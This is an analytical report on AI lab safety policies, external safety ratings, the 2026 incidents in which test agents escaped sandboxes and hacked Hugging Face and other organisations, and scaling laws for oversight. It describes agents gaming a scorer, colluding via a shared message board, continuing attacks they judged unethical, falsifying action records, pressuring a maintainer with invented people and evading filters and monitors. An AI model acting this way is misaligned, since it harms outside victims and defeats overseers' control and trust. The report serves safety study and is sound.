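Anthropic rewrote its safety policy in February 2026. Semafor reported that the company had dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, and would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. The new policy relies instead on published safety roadmaps and risk reports. Outsiders can easily check whether the company has published a risk report, but publishing one is a much weaker commitment than pausing development.

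A serious argument for the change is that if a careful company stops alone, it may lose customers and influence to less careful rivals, and the most capable models may end up with worse protection. But a pause pledge matters most in a close race, when stopping is expensive and safeguards are likely to lag, and the new terms wouldn't require Anthropic to stop in that situation.

Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or voided pledges to pause unilaterally, which they called "moving goalposts". Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) concluded that the voluntary system had begun to erode before governments had a durable replacement.

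### OpenAI's requirements for GPT-6 Astra

The 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* commits the company not to deploy a model that reaches the High capability level until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks. At the Critical level, the framework also requires safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release the model. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders, recommends safeguards. The company's leadership can accept or reject the recommendations, and a board committee oversees the decisions.

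Once OpenAI put Astra at the Critical level, security inside the laboratory became a condition of continuing to work on it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, describes what the company has changed besides extending its monitoring:

- It trains frontier models without live internet access.
- It runs them in sandboxes (closed environments with restricted privileges) on virtual machines, and cuts the whole computing cluster off from the internet.
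- Teams of its strongest models try to escape or to contact agents they should be isolated from, which tests whether the barriers hold.

OpenAI says it made these changes after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July. The breach probably did more than the written framework to bring them about.

OpenAI also says it has introduced safety cases, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments that a system is safe for a particular use. In September the company described them more modestly, as "an aspirational north star", according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. It acknowledged that developers would struggle to make safety cases as rigorous for AI as they are in aviation and nuclear power, because each new level of capability can bring unpredicted behaviour.

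The public account of the new containment comes from OpenAI itself. AISI tested Astra's capabilities before release, but that kind of test doesn't cover the network the model runs on. OpenAI's advisory group and board committee may review its safety decisions, but both are part of the company.

Some of the promises now have a legal counterpart. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company plans to comply with California's law on frontier AI and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, the framework includes encrypting unreleased weights, requiring more than one person to approve sensitive actions, and aligning with standards such as ISO 27001. These measures are sensible, but ISO 27001, which certifies that an organisation manages security systematically, doesn't establish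 which of RAND's attackers the organisation could stop.

It is also unclear who would enforce some of the commitments. Researchers from the University of Oxford and SaferAI analysed public documents from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind and found no named person or team with the power to pause or restrict a model. They found a named role that can approve temporary use of a model before an audit is complete, but none that can withdraw that approval, Help Net Security reported. The companies may have assigned these jobs privately.

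### Grades from outside

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, publishes the best-known ratings. For the summer 2026 edition, seven volunteer experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and accountability, and information sharing. They based their grades on public documents, news reports and the companies' answers to a survey.

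The table compares three editions. The 2024 grades come from an IEEE Spectrum article quoted in a forum post, *"Future of Life Institute" AI Company Safety Assessment Report 2024*, which gives only an upper limit on most companies' grades.

| Company | 2024 | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 | Summer 2026 score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C | C+ | C+ | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | D+ or lower | C+ | C | 2.28 |
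| Google DeepMind | D+ or lower | C | C | 2.01 |
| Meta | F | D | D+ | 1.32 |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) | D+ or lower | D | D- | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | – | D- | D- | 0.87 |
| xAI | D+ or lower | D | F | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | – | D | F | 0.47 |
| Mistral | – | – | F | 0.33 |

The leading companies improved between 2024 and winter 2025, but not since. OpenAI's later fall from C+ to C may mean very little, because its new score of 2.28 is just below the 2.3 needed for a C+. The declines at xAI and DeepSeek are larger. Both previously had a D, which requires at least 1.0, so xAI lost at least 0.35 points and DeepSeek at least 0.53.

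Existential safety, which concerns control of much more powerful systems, was the weakest domain. Six of the nine companies failed it, and the best grade was a D+. The reviewers doubted that companies could rely on reading models' reasoning, because "detection is not prevention". That criticism is fair for monitoring that only reports an action afterwards, but less fair for a monitor that can block the action.

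SaferAI, a French non-profit, rates companies more narrowly on how they manage risk. It gives particular weight to work done before the final training run, when a company can still change its plans easily. Time reported in July 2025 that Anthropic had the highest score, 35%, followed by OpenAI with 33%. Although the two organisations use different methods, both rank Anthropic and OpenAI highest and give neither a good score.

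If reviewers expect more as models become more dangerous, a company has to improve its practices just to keep its C+. The grades would then reflect whether protection is sufficient more than how much it has improved. But a grade could also change because the panel, the indicators or the amount of information changed between editions.

### What published documents leave out

A rating based on documents can underrate a company that does good work without disclosing it. This is a particular problem for security, where secrecy is often sensible. Information sharing accounts for 10 of the index's 37 indicators, more than any other domain, and none of the six domains is devoted to security. *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025) reports that in winter 2025 five companies took part in the institute's survey for the first time. A company could earn a better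 grade just by answering such a survey.

Documents can also make a company's security look better than it is. Help Net Security describes how controls can weaken while the written policy stays the same. This can happen through small decisions that each seem reasonable, such as granting one more exception to an access rule or removing a monitoring rule that has never caught anything.

Both errors occurred in 2026. The index's July edition ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment because of its broad set of evaluations and its work with outside testers. That same month, agents in one of OpenAI's evaluations broke into Hugging Face. The reviewers also criticised companies for retreating from their pause pledges. Within weeks, OpenAI and Anthropic had both paused some of their riskiest work, at least for a time, even though they had weakened their written commitments.

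The pledges are still necessary despite the pauses. A company that pauses after an embarrassing breach can resume whenever it chooses, and outsiders have no agreed standard for judging whether it resumed too early. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) rightly cautions that the scores don't certify how safely any model performs in use. The scores are better evidence of what companies are willing to commit to in public.

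### Practices that capabilities have outpaced

The AI Security Institute (AISI) has seen more than most raters, because it tests unreleased models and has red-teamed companies' internal monitors. On 12 October 2026 it concluded that rapid progress in capabilities had "outpaced several practices used to manage risk and oversee frontier systems". *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (AISI, 2026) attributes this especially to risks that now emerge during development.

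Companies built many of their early commitments around release. They would test a finished model, add safeguards and then let the public use it. If an agent can attack a real company during training or testing, a check before release comes too late. AISI's conclusion that several practices have not kept up with capabilities is a judgement rather than a measurement, but it is one of the few direct official answers on whether safeguards have kept pace.

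The AI Security Institute (AISI) had the same problem. In August it disclosed that agents in one of its cyber evaluations had acted against real people, and it paused its highest-risk cyber tests. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that AISI, with support from the National Cyber Security Centre, tightened controls on internet access, began monitoring evaluations in real time, and reassessed the design of its tests and their environments. By 1 October it could resume most of its work.

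The first change makes tests safer but less realistic. AISI had given the agents internet access because a real attacker would have it, and testing without that access may underestimate what a model can do. As models become more dangerous, evaluators may have to accept less accurate measurements or spend much more on convincing imitations of the internet.

The AI Security Institute (AISI) had some warning that its environments leaked information. In April 2026 it put an open-source agent, OpenClaw, in a sandbox on its research platform. AISI reported that, despite countermeasures, the agent identified the institute by name, inferred who was operating it and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research. Identifying its surroundings is not the same as escaping, so the test didn't predict the later incident, but it did show that a specialist government body could misjudge what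 its own sandbox revealed.

American agencies published similar advice on 16 October. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* lists ten voluntary practices for developers that train and test highly capable agents. SI stands for "super intelligence", the term that US agencies now have to use for AI. Operators should give agents only the access they need, route any network traffic through a monitored gateway, and watch closely for ways an agent could copy model weights or run a model unobserved. After an incident, they should confirm that the monitors, logs and shutdown mechanisms work before restarting agents.

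OpenAI, AISI and the American agencies arrived at much the same measures within about two months, which makes it easier to judge a laboratory that still lacks them. However, detailed shared guidance on containing agents appeared only after agents had broken out.

### Who can require an audit

An auditor with confidential access could examine the practices that public ratings miss. Most of that access now depends on the companies' consent. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that AISI has no legal power to make a company share a model.

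The weakness of this arrangement became clear in September, when AISI's access to new models became uncertain for reasons unrelated to the quality of its testing. Anthropic didn't give AISI its Mythos 5.1 model before release, although it had given American testers access. Later that month, the White House reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until US authorities had tested them, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* reported that a British minister confirmed in October that AISI was testing the latest generation, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

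Several governments have introduced or proposed firmer duties, though few amount to an audit:

- California's SB 53 requires frontier developers to assess catastrophic risk from their internal use of models and to report on it. The company does the assessment.
- The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission request information from developers of general-purpose models. This can reveal practices that companies don't publish, but officials have to know what to ask for.
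- An Illinois law, SB 315, brings in an audit duty from 2028.
- The UK plans to amend its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill so that organisations identify and report serious AI incidents and near misses, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*. Ministers haven't settled many of the details.

The White House accord of 29 September 2026 is broader but weaker, since it is voluntary and can't be enforced in court. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI agreed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, the Associated Press reported. Wiblin thinks the new US Congress might pass popular measures such as protection against theft of model weights and mandatory incident reporting, but a broad AI law would need 60 votes in the Senate and could still face a presidential veto.

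The timing of the Illinois audits is also a problem. If the time horizon keeps doubling about every five months, it will be roughly six times as long at the start of 2028 as in December 2026. The first auditors under the Illinois law would then be inspecting laboratories whose agents are far more capable than those that escaped in 2026. They would also need enough time and access to test the defences themselves. If they only read a company's policies, their audits would have the same weakness as the public grades.

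## Incidents in 2026: what failures in practice show

Policies and audits describe how a laboratory's protections are supposed to work. In 2026, AI agents got past several sets of protections and acted against real organisations. The laboratories then published accounts of what went wrong.

The first three rows of the table come from those accounts: OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face breach, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) and AISI's *Incident Report*. The last two rows come from September articles by the Associated Press and the Press Trust of India.

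| Incident | When it happened | When detected | Who detected it | Safeguards off or misconfigured | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face | 8–13 July | By 16 July; 19–20 July | Hugging Face; then OpenAI | Cyber classifiers and other product safeguards off; flaws in a shared software service | OpenAI stopped the test and shut down the main model |
| Claude models enter three organisations' systems | From April | 24 July | Anthropic, in a review of old test runs | Classifiers and misuse monitoring off; internet access left open by mistake | Anthropic stopped all cyber tests and began contacting those affected |
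| Agents in an AISI test target real people | 25–28 July | 28 July | AISI's security team | Cyber classifiers off; internet access open on purpose; some instructions wrong | AISI ended all runs within an hour |
| OpenAI agents probe US government sites | Summer | Disclosed by 25 September | – | – | OpenAI paused training of its latest models |
| OpenAI agent gets past an internet filter during training | 20 September | By 25 September | OpenAI | The filter failed | OpenAI stopped the run, then paused most tool-using work on its most capable models |

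The first three cases began in tests of hacking ability. To measure the most a model can do, evaluators switch off the filters that would normally block a cyberattack, so only the test environment keeps the agent from reaching outside systems.

Detection times varied widely. AISI noticed after three days, and OpenAI noticed 11 days after its agents had reached the internet. Anthropic took about three months, and it looked only because of OpenAI's disclosure.

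### The warnings before the Hugging Face breach

Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets that developers share. The OpenAI agents that attacked it were working on ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can turn a known software weakness into a working attack.

Each agent ran in its own sandbox with no direct internet access, but it could get software packages from an internal service that OpenAI ran. All the agents used the same login, and the service didn't keep their activity separate, so they could notice one another and leave messages there. The containment therefore depended on shared software that nobody had designed to hold back a capable attacker.

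OpenAI also had security tools that watched for unusual network activity. Its monitors of models' reasoning weren't running on these tests. OpenAI describes several warnings in the two months before the breach:

- In mid-May, agents in training that couldn't get files they needed began leaving notes for one another on the package service. By 26 May, agents had used the service to reach the internet. Around the same time, an internal team saw an agent using this improvised message board and cases of forbidden internet access.
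- On 27 June, a security tool raised an alarm. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and recognised that agents were using the service as a message board. The on-call staff advised that the run didn't have to stop.
- On 5 July, after the agents' heavy use had crashed the service, responders discovered that agents had gained administrator control of it. They took it offline, closed the weaknesses they had found and told the software's developer about the flaw. Cyber tests resumed on 7 July.

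The next day, agents reached the internet again and set up a new message board. They later got past OpenAI's network controls through a previously unknown flaw. By 13 July they had run code on Hugging Face's production systems and downloaded four private code repositories.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded that the company had missed some warnings and failed to act on others. OpenAI accepts that, in hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. It adds that the leaders responsible for incident response didn't know about the message board, or didn't grasp its significance, when they dealt with the July outage. Yet responders had identified the board more than a week before the outage.

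A more sensitive monitor wouldn't have helped on 27 June, because the existing one had already raised an alarm and people had correctly traced its source. They treated the alarm as a nuisance in a test that was supposed to involve hacking. Laboratory tests of monitors usually count an alarm as a success, but in practice an alarm helps only if someone with the authority to stop the work takes it seriously.

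### Why the victim disclosed it first

On 16 July, Hugging Face announced that it had caught and contained an attack on its systems by an autonomous AI agent and had reported it to law enforcement, but it didn't know who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reported that Hugging Face reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events without learning which model was behind them.

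OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but as a customer that wanted to know whether the attack had affected its own data.

OpenAI found the answer through a separate alarm on 19 July, when a security tool flagged unusual account activity inside the company. By then, agents were breaking into OpenAI's own research infrastructure. Responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored on an outside service, and contacted Hugging Face again on 20 July. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials because of the attack, and OpenAI's systems also appeared in Hugging Face's own investigation. OpenAI went public on 21 July.

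OpenAI already had better evidence, because its agents had written about the attack in their reasoning and on the message board, but nobody was reading those records while the tests ran. OpenAI says the reasoning monitor it has since deployed would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is plausible because the agents were explicit about what they were doing, but it is OpenAI's own estimate, made after it knew what to look for.

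Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reported that Hugging Face's defenders tried to analyse the attack with leading American models. The models' guardrails hindered this work, so the defenders used the open-weight model GLM-5.2 instead.

### What METR found

OpenAI let two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, investigate on its premises for six days. METR published their findings in August as *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). About 1,200 agents used the main message board to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Roughly 95% of the agents ran on an internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and nearly all the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

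The attack began with tasks that probably had no solution. ExploitGym's 898 tasks include 198 that no model had solved in OpenAI's own tests, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board came from that group. Agents stuck on these tasks looked for a way to fool the automated scorer. Within hours they had worked out how to generate the right answers, but they expected the scorer to check how they had obtained them. They broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI hadn't set up any such check, so the agents could have submitted their answers and passed.

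METR found that the agents recognised the attack as out of scope and unethical but joined in anyway, reasoning that it would help the other agents. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% soon took part, although each had started with a separate task. A control evaluation that tests one agent at a time could miss this kind of failure.

METR also found that in about 7% of the transcripts, an agent had falsified the recorded result of one of its actions. These attempts were small and obvious, and were aimed at the automated scorer rather than human readers. They are still a problem for monitors that read only actions, because those monitors depend on the record being accurate. OpenAI says that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. That is hard to reconcile with METR's finding unless the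 monitors read a different record from the transcripts METR received.

OpenAI traced the behaviour to training. Cheating increased over the training runs that led to the research model, and attempts to probe the surrounding computer systems also increased in at least one run. Some of these shortcuts earned a reward, so training reinforced them. METR couldn't check this explanation because its agreement with OpenAI excluded how the behaviour arose, whether the safeguards worked and whether the planned fixes would help. According to The Decoder, METR had earlier argued that such an investigation should cover root causes and planned countermeasures, and that doing so could take weeks or months.

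The investigation was itself AI-assisted safety research. The transcripts were so long that the researchers had to delegate most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. METR says it couldn't have done the work in the time available without these agents, and the investigation used about $400,000 worth of computing credits. But the agents made mistakes that the researchers didn't notice for some time, and often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript they were reading. In one case, the summary didn't make clear that an agent's behaviour had been malicious and deceptive. METR saw no sign that Sol had lied, but isn't confident that it would have noticed.

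### Anthropic's and AISI's cases

Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs in which a Claude model could have reached the internet. It found three incidents, across six runs, in which a model broke into a real organisation's systems while looking for its fictional target. The models had been told they were in a simulation with no internet access, but the access was live because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that provided the test environment. Anthropic reached two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed the break-in.

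Three different models were involved, and they reacted differently to signs that their targets were real:

- Claude Opus 4.7 eventually recognised in all four of its runs that it was attacking a real company, and continued each time. It reached a database with several hundred rows of the company's data.
- Claude Mythos 5 noted that its plan would be unacceptable on the real internet, then persuaded itself that it was still in a simulation. It published a malicious software package, which ran on 15 real systems in about an hour.
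- An unreleased research model concluded that the system it had broken into was real, and stopped.

Anthropic considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models' values. That fairly describes how they began, since a model told that everything is simulated has some reason to believe it. It is less convincing for Opus 4.7, which continued after working out that this was untrue. The newest model behaved best, but Anthropic warns against inferring a trend from three isolated cases.

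AISI deliberately gave its agents internet access. It ran a cyber challenge 122 times with seven models, and in 10 runs agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting harm, but says that in several cases the outcome depended on a person's vigilance rather than a technical barrier.

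AISI identified five possible contributing factors, according to a summary of its technical report by the law firm Pinsent Masons. One was that nobody had told the agents what they were forbidden to do on the internet. OpenAI made the same point about the run in which GPT-5.6 Sol overstepped. Some instructions also wrongly implied that the task couldn't be solved within its limits, although agents overstepped in some runs where they had everything they needed.

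AISI also admits that it had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as capabilities advanced". Nobody noticed that the old arrangement was no longer sufficient until an agent set off an alarm AISI had installed for other purposes.

OpenAI's September incident happened after the company had tightened its controls. According to the Press Trust of India, an agent in a training run got past an internet filter and asked an outside chatbot questions. This was far less serious than breaking into a company, and OpenAI stopped the run and reported the incident within five days. The new controls seem to have limited the damage but failed at their purpose, which was to keep agents off the internet. Reuters reported that Anthropic also disclosed a fourth hacking incident that month.

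### How often models overstep in tests

Unlike incidents, tests can show how often a failure occurs. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* found that five models cheated in 7.8% to 14.1% of runs, depending on the model. It counts a run as cheating if the model takes a shortcut that is outside the task's scope or that the rules forbid. Axios gives the rates for Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.6 Sol, and The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives the rate for GPT-5.4. These rates are lower bounds because the AI monitor that counted the cases may have missed some.

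Two later tests covered more serious overstepping. OpenAI built one after the Hugging Face breach to see whether a model with a difficult or impossible task attacks systems outside its assignment. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's launch blog post for the model, gives the results. AISI tested whether models would, without being asked, carry out a software supply-chain attack on simulated outsiders. TNW reported those results in September.

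| Test | Model | Share of runs |
|---|---|---|
| AISI: attempted cheating in cyber tasks | Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% |
| | GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% |
| | GPT-5.4 | 14.1% |
| OpenAI: went beyond the assigned target | GPT-5.6 Sol, without product safeguards | 48.2% |
| | GPT-6 Astra | 0.0% |
| AISI: completed a simulated attack on outsiders | GPT-5.6 Sol | 6.3% |
| | GPT-6 Astra | 29.2% |

With 475 runs per model, each rate has a margin of error of two to three percentage points. The difference between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.4 may therefore be due to chance, but Mythos Preview probably cheated less than either. AISI thinks the details of a model's training matter more than its ability, since stronger models didn't cheat more often.

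AISI points out that the consequences can grow even if models cheat no more often, because a more capable model can find shortcuts that do more damage and are harder to detect. At the same rate, more runs also lead to more incidents. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in the July experiments, and if only 1% of 30,000 agents overstepped, that would be 300 agents.

The last two tests gave conflicting results. Astra stays within its limits far better than its predecessor by OpenAI's measure, but AISI found it more than four times as likely to complete an attack it shouldn't have started. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* criticises OpenAI for leaving the independent findings out of its launch announcement, although the system card described them.

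Both results could be accurate. OpenAI modelled its test on a failure it had just studied closely, and it had good reason to train the model not to repeat it. AISI's test involved a different temptation. Completing an attack takes skill as well as willingness, so Astra's rate may be higher partly because it succeeded where Sol tried and failed. Astra also often suspected that it was in a simulation, which makes its willingness harder to judge. Together, the results show that a 0% score on one test is not evidence that a model will respect its limits in general.

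AISI also found that clearer instructions sharply reduced the rate of these attacks. In OpenAI's early experiments with ExploitGym, attacks on surrounding systems could fall more than a hundredfold when models ran with the instructions and software of OpenAI's public products. Laboratories should use such an easy and effective measure. But the agents that attacked Hugging Face had been told to use only one specified method, and METR found that they discussed this rule at length while working to get around it.

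### What the incidents can't show

Incident counts can't show that safeguards are falling behind, partly because they have no common denominator. Anthropic found 6 bad runs in 141,006, or about one in 23,500, while AISI found 10 in 122, or about one in 12. AISI's rate is roughly 1,900 times higher, mostly because the two organisations were running different tests. AISI had deliberately given its agents internet access, while most of Anthropic's runs may have had no way to reach it.

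Comparing models within one test isn't reliable either. In AISI's challenge, Mythos 5 overstepped in 9 of 43 runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of 35. But some later agents found and used accounts and files that an earlier agent had left behind, so the runs weren't independent. Incident totals also depend on the counting method, since the Hugging Face breach could count as one incident or as 700.

Disclosure has also increased. Anthropic's incidents went back to April, and the public would probably not know about them if OpenAI hadn't disclosed first. A similar review of runs from 2025 might have found such cases, or none. Incidents may also be undercounted, since organisations that have been attacked don't always notice.

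Attempts that safeguards stop rarely become public. AISI describes one from its cheating study, in which a model given an accidentally impossible task ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's systems. The attempt set off an alarm and did no damage. Nobody knows how many such attempts fail for each one that succeeds, so nobody can say whether containment is getting better or worse.

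The three best-documented cases involved test versions without the usual safeguards, so they are poor evidence about the products that ordinary people use. Anthropic says the safeguards on its public models would have blocked what its test versions did. OpenAI's coding product has an automatic reviewer that checks an agent's riskier actions. OpenAI ran this reviewer on some of the July transcripts and found that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions. These claims are believable, though neither company has had them checked independently.

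These incidents are much better evidence about laboratories, where AI-assisted safety research would take place and where agents often run with fewer protections. A single incident can show that a particular protection was insufficient, even though a handful can't establish a trend. OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI had each considered their test environments safe enough to use.

### The pauses and what they changed

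OpenAI blocked ExploitGym on 20 July. On 25 July, it stopped all training and use of the main research model and models derived from it. Staff had reported all related work shut down by 23 July, but on 29 July they found and stopped another version of the model.

On 18 August, OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models meant for release. It kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic stopped all its cyber tests on 23 July, the day its review found the first suspicious transcripts. At the end of August, it disclosed that it had also paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

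Both companies used the time to change how they work. Under OpenAI's new rules, which address the mistake of 27 June, staff are expected to pause an activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alarm is false. The company is also building a way to shut down every run of a given test or type of agent at once. Anthropic committed to monitoring test transcripts continuously and checking outside suppliers more closely.

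These controls probably matter more than the delay. If capabilities double every five months, a two-week delay is about a tenth of a doubling, and the companies continued other work meanwhile. The September incident came about three weeks after OpenAI restarted its largest run, so the first repairs weren't enough. OpenAI then announced a broader pause on nearly all training, testing and other use of its most capable models with tools, until it was confident in additional safeguards.

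OpenAI also shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by Reuters. Unlike the earlier pauses, this one followed from a test result. OpenAI found the problem before release and accepted a commercial cost by withholding the model.

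## Scaling models: what happens when both sides improve

A test stopped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, but past results can't establish whether a test like it would catch a similar problem in a much more capable model, because the models, the tools for overseeing them and the tools for attacking them all improve together. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) defines the "oversight gap" as the difference between the oversight that AI research needs and the oversight it gets. Automating the research could widen that gap, for example if agents produce more work than people can check, or narrow it, for example if agents do much of the checking.

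Researchers have tried to work out what decides such contests by fitting simple formulas to experimental results. Most of the experiments used small or old AI models, so the findings are a better guide to what affects the outcome than to the odds in any laboratory today.

### The odds for a weaker overseer

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, treat oversight as a game between two AI models. One tries to get away with something, and the other, usually weaker, tries to stop it. The researchers rate both players with Elo, the rating system used in chess, in which only the difference between two ratings matters. If the overseen model's rating is higher than the overseer's by some gap, the overseer's chance of winning is

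1 / (1 + 10^(gap/400))

| Gap in the overseen model's favour | 10^(gap/400) | Overseer's chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 50% |
| 200 | 3.16 | 24% |
| 400 | 10 | 9% |

Elo is a logarithmic scale, as *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* (2022) points out. Every 400 points of lead multiplies the odds of winning by ten, so an overseer 400 points ahead wins 91% of the time.

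If both players gain 300 points, the odds stay the same. An overseer can therefore improve a great deal without making oversight any safer, and its odds get worse whenever the overseen model improves faster.

These ratings measure skill at one game. To extrapolate to stronger models, Engels and colleagues needed to know how that skill depends on general ability. They measured general ability with ratings from Chatbot Arena, a public ranking based on people's votes between chatbots' answers. They expected three phases. Below some level of general ability, a model can't play the game at all, so small improvements don't help. Above that level, its game rating rises in a straight line with its general rating. Eventually the game rating levels off because no better play is possible. Results from a simple counting game with a known winning strategy roughly fitted this pattern.

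The slope of the middle phase can differ between the two roles. If 100 points of general ability add 100 points to a model's skill at hiding things but only 50 to its skill at finding them, the model that hides gains an advantage when both models improve equally in general ability. The researchers estimated these slopes for four games.

| Game | What happens | Effect of greater general ability | Estimated oversight success at a 400-point gap in general ability |
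|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | Two models argue for opposing answers, and a judge picks one | Judges improve, debaters don't | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Five villagers try to identify a hidden killer | Both sides improve, villagers faster | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | A model hides a malicious function in a program, and an overseer looks for it | Both sides improve, the hiding model faster | 10.0% |
| Wargames | A model tries to escape from a fictional AI company in a role-play | Overseers improve, escaping models mostly don't | 9.4% |

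The 400-point gap here is in general ability, not game rating, so the formula doesn't apply to it directly. The Debate result is also less impressive than it looks, because a judge that picks a side at random is right half the time, while random play almost never wins the other games.

None of the four figures comes from an actual match between models 400 points apart. The models that Engels and colleagues tested had general ratings between 1103 and 1377, a range of only 274 points, so the estimates assume that the straight lines continue beyond that range. A 400-point gap is also wider than the gap between a model with 3 billion parameters and the version of ChatGPT-4o at the top of their list. Google's Gemini Flash 1.5 and 2.0 were only 85 points apart. A developer that uses each model to oversee its immediate successor would probably face much better odds than the table suggests.

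The Backdoor Code result looks the most worrying because the model that hides the backdoor gains more from general ability than the overseer does. However, the stronger models wrote working backdoors more often but were no better at hiding them. This part of their advantage should shrink once nearly every model can write a working backdoor, although later models may also learn to hide them better.

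### When a chain of overseers helps

A developer could try to avoid a large gap by overseeing in steps. A trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees a model slightly stronger than itself, and so on. Each step is easier than overseeing the strongest model directly, but every step has to succeed.

Suppose that neither role has an advantage between equally capable models, and that one point of general ability adds one point to both skills. If the target model is 400 points above the first overseer, direct oversight succeeds 9% of the time. Splitting the gap into two steps of 200 points lowers the success rate to about 6%, because each step succeeds 24% of the time and both must succeed.

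Now suppose the task favours overseers, giving them a 600-point lead over equally capable opponents. The target is 1,000 points more capable than the first overseer. If that overseer supervises the target directly, it is 400 points behind and has a 9% chance of winning. In a chain of five steps, each to a system 200 points more capable than the last, the overseer is 400 points ahead at every step and has a 91% chance of winning each one. The chance of winning all five is 62%.

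A chain can therefore help a lot if the task strongly favours the overseer, but it can't create that advantage. It stops helping if the overseen models gain skill faster than their overseers. In Backdoor Code, Engels and colleagues found that two steps were best over a middle range of gaps between overseer and overseen model, and a single step was best beyond that range.

The calculation assumes that a model is trustworthy once it passes its check, and that the steps fail independently. But a model that deceived its overseer could deliberately approve an untrustworthy successor, and one early failure would undermine every later step.

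Even 62% would be a poor safety record, and a developer would have to repeat the process for later models. If each round has a probability *p* of permanently losing control, the chance of still having control after *k* rounds is (1 − *p*)^*k*. Engels and colleagues use this to define a "control half-life", the time until that chance falls to 50%. With one round every three months, the half-life is about 17 years if *p* is 1% and about 20 months if *p* is 10%. The half-life is shorter if models improve faster than their overseers and *p* rises from round to round.

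### Attack and defence with more computing power

Developers and outside attackers can both buy more computing power. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, FAR.AI, 2024) examines which side gains more from it. The researchers mostly tested classifiers, models that sort text into categories such as spam and not spam, because software can easily check whether an attack has changed the answer. The classifiers ranged from 7.6 million to about 12 billion parameters. The defence was adversarial training, in which a developer attacks its own model, trains it on the successful attacks and repeats the process.

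Larger models weren't reliably harder to attack. On the film review task, attacks succeeded almost every time against the smallest model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. On the spam task, a model more than 50 times larger than another was easier to attack. Adversarial training worked much more consistently. On several tasks, five rounds of it cut the attack success rate from above 90% to below 20%.

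For any given model, when the defender doubled the compute used for adversarial training, the attacker could keep the same success rate without doubling its own compute. But larger models shifted the balance towards the defender. If that trend continued, attacking a large enough model would take more compute than defending it.

A defender trains a model once, while the attacks in this study had to be computed separately for each text. An attacker who finds a universal jailbreak avoids most of that computation. After training, larger models resisted attacks that differed slightly from those they had trained on, but no model reliably resisted a kind that differed more.

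*Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026), a later analysis of the same data, supports the hopeful part of this result. Canale found that the computing power needed for adversarial training to bring attack success below 10% grew as model size to the power of 0.60. A model ten times larger would therefore need about four times as much adversarial training (10^0.6, with a 95% interval of 2.6 to 6 times). Since training the model itself took ten times as much computing power, the defence would take up a smaller share of the total.

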